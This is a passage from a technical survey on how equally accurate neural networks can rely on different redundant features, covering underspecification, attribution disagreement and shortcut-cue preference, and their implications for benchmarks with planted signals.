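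The designer can also search for such a network. Fisher and colleagues suggest heuristic methods such as simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective. Another approach, based on their objective for the lower end, is to train a network on a mix of ordinary images and images whose mask region comes from a different image. The altered images keep their original labels, so the network can lower its training loss by using information outside the mask. If its loss on ordinary images stays within the tolerance, the designer has found a good model with low reliance on the planted signal.

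If the search fails, the question stays open, since a better search might have succeeded. Retraining with different random starting weights is a particularly weak search, because it finds only models that the training procedure tends to produce. The comparison by Xin and colleagues shows that, for trees, these can be a small part of the Rashomon set. Nobody has a complete list of the set for neural networks, so it is unknown how much of it retraining misses. To show that every accurate network must use the planted signal, a designer needs an argument from the construction of the data, for example that nothing outside the mask carries information about the label.

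## Underspecification in trained models

A low $MCR_-$ shows that a model can perform well without the planted signal. How often a benchmark designer will encounter such a model depends on which models training produces.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) studies the models that ordinary training returns. It defines a pipeline as the model class, the training data, the procedure that selects a model, and the check of that model on held-out data from the same distribution. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out loss. This resembles the definition of a Rashomon set, but underspecification also depends on the training procedure. Changing the optimiser or the starting weights can make a pipeline more or less underspecified without changing the Rashomon set.

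### How training settles on one model

Take the exact-copy example again, with a linear model $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and $X_2$ always equal to $X_1$. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves each one against the derivative of the loss. Because the two features are equal in every observation, the two derivatives are equal as well. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. With enough data, training brings the sum of the weights to 1, and the final weights are

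$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

If every run starts with both weights at zero, every run ends with the average of the two features, which has a reliance of 3 on each. The Rashomon set is as wide as before, but this pipeline is not underspecified. With random initial weights, one run might have $d = 0.6$ and another $d = -0.6$. Their reliance on $X_1$ would be about 6.1 and 1.3, at the same loss of 0.25. The order of the training examples has no effect here, since every batch moves the two weights equally.

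D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology with the same structure. In a standard epidemic model, infections at first grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only this difference. When they fitted both parameters to the early stage of a simulated epidemic, the result depended on the starting value of $D$. Two fitted models could match the early data equally well but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

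Some failures resemble those caused by underspecification but persist after retraining. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion with surgical ink. If the ink reflects something the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't otherwise show, the most accurate model has to use it, so every well-trained network will have the defect of relying on ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without the defect would be just as accurate, and whether a particular network has it depends on chance details of training. A designer who trains only one network can't tell which case applies to the benchmark.

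### Retraining and stress tests

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed (the number used to generate the initial weights and other random choices). They confirm that the models have nearly equal held-out scores, then compare them on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary held-out data do not. Some stress tests use a subgroup of the data or data from a new source. Others involve altering individual inputs and measuring how each prediction changes.

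A wide spread of stress-test scores could arise by chance if the test set is small, or because some models are better overall. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also check whether the differences are systematic and whether the held-out score predicts them.

One of their medical cases is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned 10 copies of a pre-trained network, varying only the random initialisation at that stage. The stress test used 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the copies on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test set (p = 0.007, allowing for the difference in sample size). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on each of the four familiar cameras, but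 clearly different calibration on the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues' language experiment comes closer to measuring the use of a particular cue. They pre-trained the language model BERT on general text with 5 random seeds, then fine-tuned each version with 20 more seeds per task, which gave 100 models per task. The tasks were rating how similar two sentences are and deciding which person a pronoun refers to. For the stress test, they used sentences about people in various professions and measured the gap in each model's output between sentences that mentioned a man and sentences that mentioned a woman. They then correlated this gap with the actual share of women in each profession.

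| Task | Held-out score | Correlation of the gender gap with employment statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The held-out scores are almost constant, while the correlation with employment statistics roughly doubles from the lowest model to the highest. A model's held-out score is only weakly related to the strength of its stereotype. The rank correlation between them (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated) is 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A model can therefore do these tasks well whether or not it relies strongly on gender.

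Retraining is a weak way to search the whole Rashomon set, but it works for studying which models training produces. D'Amour and colleagues point out that their experiments still underestimate the variation among those models, because most varied only the random seed, while a real project also involves many arbitrary choices about the optimiser, batch size and other settings.

### From behaviour to feature use

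All of these tests measure how models behave when the inputs change. The claim that the models use different features is an inference from that behavior, and some tests support it better than others.

The inference is weak when a stress test alters everything at once. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Their mean accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. The copies could all rely on the same part of each picture and differ only in how much accuracy they lose when the pixels are coarse. The same applies to the retinal cameras.

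Evidence from genetics shows that differences in feature use can make models perform differently on new data. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear (one predicts another almost perfectly), so geneticists often sort them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives, so the models differed in feature use by design. They performed about equally well on British test data but varied far more on data from people in a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135. Redundant features can thus produce the pattern that the stress tests found in networks, though other differences between networks could produce it too.

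A test that changes only chosen inputs supports a stronger conclusion. One such test used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the health records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests, which most patients routinely have in the morning. Doctors often order extra blood tests at other hours for patients they are worried about, and these tend to cover fewer substances. A model could therefore learn from the pattern of testing as well as from the results.

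D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network. The held-out scores ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on a metric suited to rare events. They then shifted the time of day of each patient's records, and in a further experiment also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. The changes affected two networks that differed only in their seed very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

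This is close to the switching that defines model reliance, but less clean, because removing a blood test also removes some information about the patient's body. However, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without the time of day in a preliminary experiment, and its held-out performance was identical. The time of day was therefore redundant for this task, but some of the networks still used it heavily.

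### When attributions of good models disagree

Attributions should give a more direct view of feature use than a stress test. Several recent studies have found that attributions often differ between models that perform equally well. This can mean that the models rely on different features, but the difference can also come from the attribution method.

Attribution methods can themselves cause disagreement. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs on one model give slightly different scores. Rerunning the method on an unchanged model shows how large this effect is. Methods without randomness can still measure something other than the model's reliance on a feature, such as the slope of the model's output at one exact input, and rerunning them will not reveal this. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares several methods on the same network with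 the same seed and finds that their attributions differ, which the network alone can't explain. For this reason, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) computes both SHAP and LIME for every retrained model. If two unrelated methods show the same difference between models, the models are the likelier cause.

Two networks can also get similar attribution maps while relying on different features, if the attribution method hardly responds to the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check for this by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the tester replaces a network's weights with random values and sees whether the attribution changes. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, fail. A method that fails is useless for comparing models, although passing does not guarantee that a method is faithful.

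#### Networks with different sources of randomness

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic comparison of retrained networks. Three conditions varied only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, or only the random sequence of dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training). A fourth varied all three. They trained 100 networks per condition for every dataset and batch size, or 8,000 in total.

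Three of the five datasets are tabular: recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, handwritten digits with 64, and simulated waveforms with 21. The researchers used a small network with two hidden layers for these and ResNet-20 for the two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy varied little within a condition, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points on the image datasets and 1.8 points on the tabular ones. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best network's, and repeated the analysis for tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

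For each pair of these networks and each input that both labelled the same way, Apicella and colleagues measured the share of top-scoring features (the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%) that the two attributions had in common. On the tabular data, different initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap, about as low as when everything varied. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. This fits the linear example, in which the initial weights determined the reliance and the order of the data did not matter, although real networks are far more complicated. On the image data, the overlap varied much less between conditions.

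Apicella and colleagues used four methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the output backwards through the network), and occlusion (which covers part of the input and records the change in output). With fixed settings, all four are deterministic, so random noise in the method can't explain the disagreement. A fixed quirk of the method also can't easily explain why initial weights matter more than data order on the tabular data. The networks must differ somehow, and the trends were consistent across all four methods, including occlusion, which changes the input itself.

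It is less certain whether they differ in reliance. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Images call for further caution because neighbouring pixels are often nearly redundant. Two networks could both recognise a shoe by its heel while their highest scores fall on slightly different pixels, which would lower the overlap. This would not affect a benchmark that measures the share of attribution inside a mask, unless the shift moved attribution across the mask's boundary.

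They suggest that the separation may be weaker on images partly because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, which makes accidental agreement more likely than in a small table. But two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are, and having more features only makes the overlap less variable. A better explanation might be that attributions for photographs tend to concentrate on the object in the middle, or that the two kinds of network learn differently. The design can't separate these two explanations, because no dataset was used with both kinds of network.

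#### Models of different kinds

A network, a decision tree and a linear model can all be accurate on the same table. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examines whether explanations of such models' predictions agree. The study covers 24 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and criminal justice, with three seeds and five types of model. Four combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and the fifth is logistic regression. For each test input that all five models labelled the same way, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by their SHAP values in each model and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of models.

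In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. On a census dataset about income, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of logistic regression were education, sex and age.

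The models are less equivalent than Thackshanaramana's phrase "identical predictive behavior" suggests. On average, all five agreed on 68.3% of inputs, and the comparison covers only those. Logistic regression had a mean accuracy of 0.792, 3.5 percentage points below XGBoost. Some of the difference in attributions may therefore arise because the linear model missed something the trees learned, such as an interaction between two features. The SHAP value of feature $j$ in a linear model is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which does not depend on the values of the other features, whereas in a tree the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

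Random noise in SHAP is too small to explain the variance between models. TreeSHAP, the version for trees, gave the same result every time, and KernelSHAP, the sampling version used for logistic regression, had a variance of 0.007 across repeated runs. The variance between models was 0.145, about 20 times as large. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP can treat absent features differently, so comparing trees with logistic regression changes both the model and the attribution method. Repeated runs can't separate these two effects.

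Thackshanaramana repeated the analysis on five datasets using LIME, with the same procedure for every model. The gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana's explanation is that LIME approximates every model with a local linear one, which blurs the difference between a tree and a linear model. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if it had come partly from the mismatch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. Running KernelSHAP on all five models, with the same reference data, would show which explanation is right.

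The choice of SHAP version matters especially for redundant features. Thackshanaramana's proofs use a version that fills in absent features with values that fit the known ones. In the exact-copy example, knowing $X_1$ reveals $X_2$, so this version splits the credit equally between them for every model $f_a$, including the one that uses only $X_1$. Its attributions can therefore agree perfectly for models that rely on entirely different features. A version that draws absent features independently of the known ones would instead credit the two features in the proportions $a$ and $1-a$.

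A further experiment was meant to rule out the effects of training. On 20 datasets with fixed training and test data, the correlation was exactly 1.000 between two XGBoost models with different seeds and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains nothing. But boosted trees are deterministic unless each tree is trained on a random subset of the rows or columns, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* notes, and XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default. The study used default settings elsewhere, so the two seeds probably produced the same model.

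*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines a case where the seed does have an effect. It trains 50 models on the same data with random 80% subsampling and compares their SHAP values on one fixed test set. The order of the two features was unstable across these models in 23% of feature pairs. The figure was 37% when each model had a different split of the data, so a study that lets the data change along with the model will overstate the disagreement between models.

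Thackshanaramana's own results for neural networks agree with this. In a comparison of three kinds of model, pairs of networks had a mean correlation of 0.552, hardly more than pairs of a network and a tree model (0.509). The mean was 0.717 for pairs of tree models and 0.827 for pairs of linear models. Thackshanaramana suspects the cause is that training from different starting weights reaches different solutions, but admits that the theory does not cover this. The result for networks is the most relevant in the study because most image benchmarks test networks, but it is also the only one without a control for the suspected cause.

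#### Policies with identical behaviour

Models with equal accuracy and matching labels can still behave differently on some inputs. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) rules out most of these differences. It studies policies, which are models that choose an action in each state of an environment. In the paper's environment, a taxi has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel, and a state consists of 10 numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination.

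Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy its actions. They compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. For each of these 82, they ranked the 10 features by gradient, averaged over the states in the training data, and many of the rankings differed.

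The differences are small, though. Gross and colleagues list 21 of the policies, which have nine different rankings. All nine have the same five features at the top and differ only in the order within the top five and within the bottom five. The two least similar rankings have a correlation of about 0.85, so no pair would count as a disagreement by Thackshanaramana's threshold of 0.5. A benchmark that compared the top five features with a five-feature mask would give all 21 policies the same score.

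The ranking is also doubtful evidence of which features the policies rely on. The feature "done" ranks first for every listed policy. If this flag changes only when the episode ends, as its name suggests, it is constant whenever the taxi has to act, and scrambling it over those states would change nothing. Its gradient can still be large, because a gradient measures how the output would respond if the flag changed, even if it never does. The model checker also compared behaviour only in states that the policies reach, while the gradients were averaged over a dataset that covers the whole environment. Two policies' rankings could therefore differ because the policies act differently in states that neither visits.

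The policies do have real differences. Gross and colleagues took five policies that were identical for five jobs and tested them on seven, where their probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. Like D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, this doesn't identify the features responsible, and Gross and colleagues leave the link between attributions and particular shifts to future work. The environment is small enough to measure each policy's reliance on features directly, by scrambling one feature at a time over the reachable states and counting how many of the policy's actions change.

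### Telling reliance from noise

The same kind of control would work for the networks in a benchmark. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 0.10, but the attribution for the first highlights the planted shape and the attribution for the second highlights a redundant patch of background. The designer replaces only the shape in each test image with the same region of another image, then runs a second test that replaces only the patch. If replacing the shape raises the loss to 0.60 for the first network and only 0.12 for the second, and replacing the patch reverses this pattern, the attributions reflected a real difference in reliance. If both networks' losses rise to about 0.40 in both tests, their reliance is similar and the difference between the attributions came from the attribution method.

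The designer has to replace the two features separately, because replacing both at once would hurt both networks' performance and hide which feature each one uses. Both networks should also receive the same altered images. Otherwise the effect of an unlucky draw of replacements could be mistaken for a difference between the networks, just as changing the test set inflated the measured instability in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

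## Which redundant feature a network learns to use

In the two-object experiment, Zhang and colleagues' network relied on the objects at the edge of the image. If the network were retrained a hundred times, half of the new networks might rely on the central objects instead, or all hundred might rely on the edge objects. The data allow a network to use either, but training does not lead to each redundant feature equally often.

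### Scatter and systematic avoidance

Redundant features can undermine a mask in two ways. The first is scatter, where some retrained networks rely on the planted signal and others use different features. The second is systematic avoidance, where nearly all of them ignore the planted feature and use an easier one.

Retraining with new seeds shows when networks rely on different redundant features, but not when they all avoid the planted one, because then the networks agree. A designer who sees ten networks with the same accuracy and similar attributions might conclude that all ten learned the planted signal, or might blame the attribution method if every map misses the mask.

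A small change to the exact-copy example shows how avoidance can arise. Let $X_2 = 3X_1$, as if the copy had three times the contrast of the planted feature. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is always three times that with respect to $w_1$, so each step of gradient descent moves $w_2$ three times as far. If both weights start at zero, training ends when $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, which gives $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The planted feature supplies 10% of the prediction and the copy 90%. Model reliance is 1.08 on the planted feature and about 7.5 on the copy.

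In general, a copy $k$ times as large gets $k^2$ times the planted feature's share. The Rashomon set still contains a model that uses only $X_1$, but training from small initial weights will not produce it. Large random initial weights would bring back some variation between runs.

### Four cues that identify the same class

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested for this kind of preference in real networks. The possible images form a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. They trained networks only on the diagonal, where the first colour always occurs with the first shape, the second with the second, and so on. Colour and shape then identify the class equally well. The same construction works with more than two cues.

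The images off the diagonal show which cue a network learned. Suppose class 1 contained the small objects, class 2 the triangles and class 3 the blue objects. A small blue triangle never occurred in training. If the network puts it in class 1, it is using scale; if it chooses class 2, it is using shape; and if it chooses class 3, it is using colour.

To summarise the answers over the whole grid, Scimeca and colleagues calculate an unbiased accuracy for each cue. With $K$ cues that take $L$ values each, the unbiased accuracy for cue $k$ is

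$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{i_1, \ldots, i_K} \Pr[f(X_{i_1, \ldots, i_K}) = i_k]$$

where $X_{i_1, \ldots, i_K}$ is a random image with value $i_1$ of the first cue, $i_2$ of the second, and so on. This is the accuracy that the network would have if cue $k$ alone defined the correct answer. A network that relies only on colour scores 1 for colour and $1/L$ for every other cue, because another cue agrees with colour in one cell out of $L$.

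For their main experiment, Scimeca and colleagues added colour to DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background. Colour, shape, scale and orientation each identified the three classes. They trained a feed-forward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), each from 10 random initialisations.

In all three architectures, the unbiased accuracy for colour was near 100%. For the feed-forward network and the vision transformer, accuracy for the other three cues was at the chance level of 33.3%. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between initialisations. If a designer had planted shape in these images and overlooked the colours, retraining would have repeatedly produced networks that ignored the shape.

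Photographs of faces gave a weaker version of the same result. Scimeca and colleagues used UTKFace, a dataset labelled with each person's age, gender and ethnicity, and arranged the data so that any one of these cues was enough to tell two classes apart. Every architecture relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue dominated. None of the three could account for the networks' 100% accuracy on diagonal images, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

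That is possible, but a network that combined the labelled cues would produce the same pattern. If it took a majority vote of the three, it would be right on every diagonal image. The vote would differ from a given cue only when the other two both disagree with it, which happens in two of the eight cells, so each cue would have an unbiased accuracy of 75%.

Scimeca and colleagues also repeated the training without the most used cue. The networks then relied most on scale in DSprites and on gender in UTKFace, and the remaining cues kept their order. A designer who plants a shape, finds that networks use colour, and randomises the colours may therefore get networks that use size. Domeniconi and colleagues randomise colour, size and rotation in their dataset, which removes the three alternatives to shape in the DSprites experiment.

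### Simple rules and the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by descriptive complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, so they estimated it for each cue by counting the parameters of the narrowest ResNet20 they found that could learn the labels with a training error below 1%.

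They link a function's complexity to training through the volume of weight space it occupies. Earlier theoretical work showed that a network with randomly set weights computes a function $f$ with probability at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Complex functions therefore occupy little of the space of possible weights. If most of the weight settings that fit the diagonal data produce a network that uses colour, training will probably end at one of them.

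To compare the volumes of weight space that lead to each cue, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20 on the whole grid with labels from a single cue, which forces the network to use that cue. They then moved its weights a random distance and retrained it. Networks that started near a colour solution still used colour after large moves, while those that started near a solution for another cue gradually switched to colour as the distance grew. The distance at which a network stops using its original cue indicates the size of that cue's region.

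| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of use by ResNet20 | Order of region size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

They also connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of networks that all fit the diagonal data. The networks along almost the entire path used colour, and only those close to the orientation solution used orientation.

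The complexity estimates match the order of use exactly, though with only four cues. The evidence on volume is weaker because ResNet20 uses scale more than shape, even though shape has the larger region. The theoretical formula also gives only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but not that any particular simple function is common. The parameter counts come from ResNet20 itself, so they may measure what is easy for this architecture rather than simplicity in general.

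#### The ignored feature can be easy to see

Colour may also have an advantage on DSprites because it fills the whole object. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used two cues of equal size, each taking up 27 pixels of a 30 by 30 black-and-white image. One was a scatter of dots, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corner. The other was a code of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign, in random positions. Either cue was enough to identify the three classes.

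Networks trained on both cues reached 97% accuracy. When Wolnitza and Dellen tested them on images with only the dots, they scored 96%, but with only the symbols they scored 33%, which is chance. These figures are averages over five runs of a network with 100 hidden units. Networks with up to 10 hidden layers behaved similarly.

Removing a cue makes an image unlike those in training, so the score on symbols alone could understate how much the networks rely on them. But Wolnitza and Dellen also tested the networks on images that contained both cues. The dots were misleading in 23% of these images, and accuracy was about 76%, close to the 77% a network would get by always following the dots.

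Networks trained on images containing only the symbols reached 100% accuracy, but needed 849 passes through the data on average, compared with 95 for the dots. When the dots were misleading in 23% of the training images, the networks learned both cues, and scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on dots alone. A benchmark designer who tested the symbols alone would have found perfect accuracy, even though networks ignored the symbols when the dots were never misleading.

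*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers tried larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles (groups of networks that pool their answers), but every model's predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was replaced.

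*From the Loss Landscape* claims that a spectral analysis, which keeps the top-ranked components as the most important features, finds networks that do attend to the vehicle. Both findings could be true if networks carry information about the vehicle that does not normally reach the output. Only the vehicle's effect on the prediction matters for a mask.

### Predictivity and availability

Descriptive complexity can't fully explain which feature a network uses. Tripling a feature's contrast hardly changes the length of a program that reads it, yet in the linear example, tripling the copy's contrast raised its share of the prediction from half to 90%. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it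 from the input.

They built datasets in which they could vary the two independently. Each example has a label $y$ of −1 or 1 and two hidden features, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. In a benchmark, the planted signal would be the core feature and an overlooked rival would be the shortcut. Both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_s$. The predictivity $\rho_i$ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label, and it rises with $\mu_i$. The network receives a vector of 100 numbers,

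$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the availability of each feature.

To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on an even grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

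With predictions $\hat{y}_i$ coded as 0 or 1, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 1 and a network that uses only the core feature scores −1. Since both features carry information, even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. If a less predictive feature was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on a more predictive one. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. Networks also relied less on a feature that Hermann and colleagues had passed through several random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover but no less informative.

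The bias is small in Hermann and colleagues' linear networks because the features are not copies of each other. A single linear model therefore fits the data best, and training approaches it whatever the amplifications are. In the linear example, contrast decided the result because the features were exact copies. Many models then fit equally well, and the relative size of the features determines which one training reaches.

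Hermann and colleagues also prove a theorem that linear networks are unbiased towards available features, but it does not rule out a network avoiding a feature when features are redundant. The theorem concerns whether a particular rescaling would change the form of the learned function. Written in terms of the original features, that function is proportional to $\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c$, so it weights each feature by the square of its amplification, as in the linear example.

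According to a second theorem, a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would therefore outweigh a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification was about 1.24 times the core feature's. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the proof relies on an approximation for very wide two-layer networks and little variation within each class.

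#### Size and contrast in images

Increasing the area a feature covers in an image acts like amplifying it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) found that image classifiers tested on synthetic pictures favour the feature with the stronger signal and less noise, whether it is a texture, a shape or a colour. This suggests that colour's dominance on DSprites may be partly due to signal strength, which Scimeca and colleagues did not equalise.

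Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of area directly by training ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square, with each object's colour carrying one feature. The network relied more on the circle as it grew, up to five times its original size. At a size ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle predicted the class less reliably than the square.

They then trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background matched the label more often, accuracy fell sharply on test images where the bird and background conflicted, and it fell further than an optimal classifier's would. The networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when patches of the background were removed or when the background was grey. Attribution maps highlighted mainly the background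 for a network trained on birds at 40% scale, and the bird for a network trained at 80%.

### Learning speed

Three studies from 2026 connect these findings to how quickly networks learn a feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The error then splits into independent parts, and with squared-error loss each part shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel.

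The eigenvalues can produce large differences in learning speed. By the time a part with an eigenvalue of 10 has lost 99% of its error, a part with an eigenvalue of 1 has lost only 37%. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalues belong to directions shared by many training images, and that these eigenvalues grow with signal strength. When features are redundant, speed can also affect the final result, because once the fast feature fits the labels, little error remains to drive learning of the slow one.

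Lim and colleagues turn this into a measure of availability for real data. They calculate how closely the labels that a feature would assign to the training images align with the largest eigenvalues. On digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, the labels that a ResNet18 had wrongly learned had higher availability than the true labels.

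However, the measure would not help with perfectly redundant features. If the planted signal and its rival assign the same label to every training image, they get the same availability. The designer would have to calculate availability on images where the two disagree.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes a simpler indicator, the share of raw pixel variance that a feature explains. In a dataset of red and green digits, colour explained 25.43% of the variance, and networks learned it early. A designer who already knows the competing feature can calculate its share before training any network.

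#### When more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use at each size of dataset. They treat learning as compression. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost of $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus $D(p)$ bits per example for the labels it predicts badly. With $N$ examples the total is $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, and the theory says that the network learns the rule with the lowest total. A complex but more accurate rule replaces a simple one when

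$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex rule takes 8,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 80,000 examples.

To estimate the fixed cost of a feature, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network learned it. By this definition, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They tested the theory on coloured digits with a watermark along the right edge, and scrambled each feature to see which one the networks relied on. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

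According to the theory, if two redundant features predict the label equally well, the denominator is zero and no amount of data makes the network switch to the complex one. Marty and colleagues do not test this case, but the prediction agrees with the results for colour on DSprites and for the dots. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes separate rules for separate features, while real networks move gradually from one feature to another and may use a mixture.

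### How reliable and how visible the rival must be

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied a rival's reliability and contrast in the same experiment. They laid a faint texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with 10 object classes. The texture matched the object's class with probability $p$, so it carried no information at $p = 0.10$ and was perfectly reliable at $p = 1$. They represented the images in seven ways, mostly with pretrained networks that they left unchanged, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The table gives the share of conflicting test images that the classifiers assigned to the texture's class instead of the object's.

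| Strength of the texture | $p = 0.10$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 19% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 25% | 79% |
| 0.35 | 5% | 29% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 34% | 90% |

Contrast and reliability both matter, but reliability matters more over this range. The network's answers followed the faintest texture, when it was perfectly reliable, more often than the strongest one at $p = 0.75$. A redundant feature can therefore still cause problems at low contrast. Degrading the images did not prevent the problem either, as long as the texture still predicted the label.

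Park and colleagues emphasise how reliable a cue is early in learning, but their other experiment suggests that recent training matters more. They trained whole networks on images with uninformative textures, then fine-tuned them on images with highly predictive textures. Before fine-tuning, the networks followed the texture on 7% of conflicting images. This rose to 83% after one pass through the new data and 100% after 48 passes. A benchmark designer therefore can't assume that a network trained to use objects will keep using them after further training.

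### Predicting the fate of a planted signal

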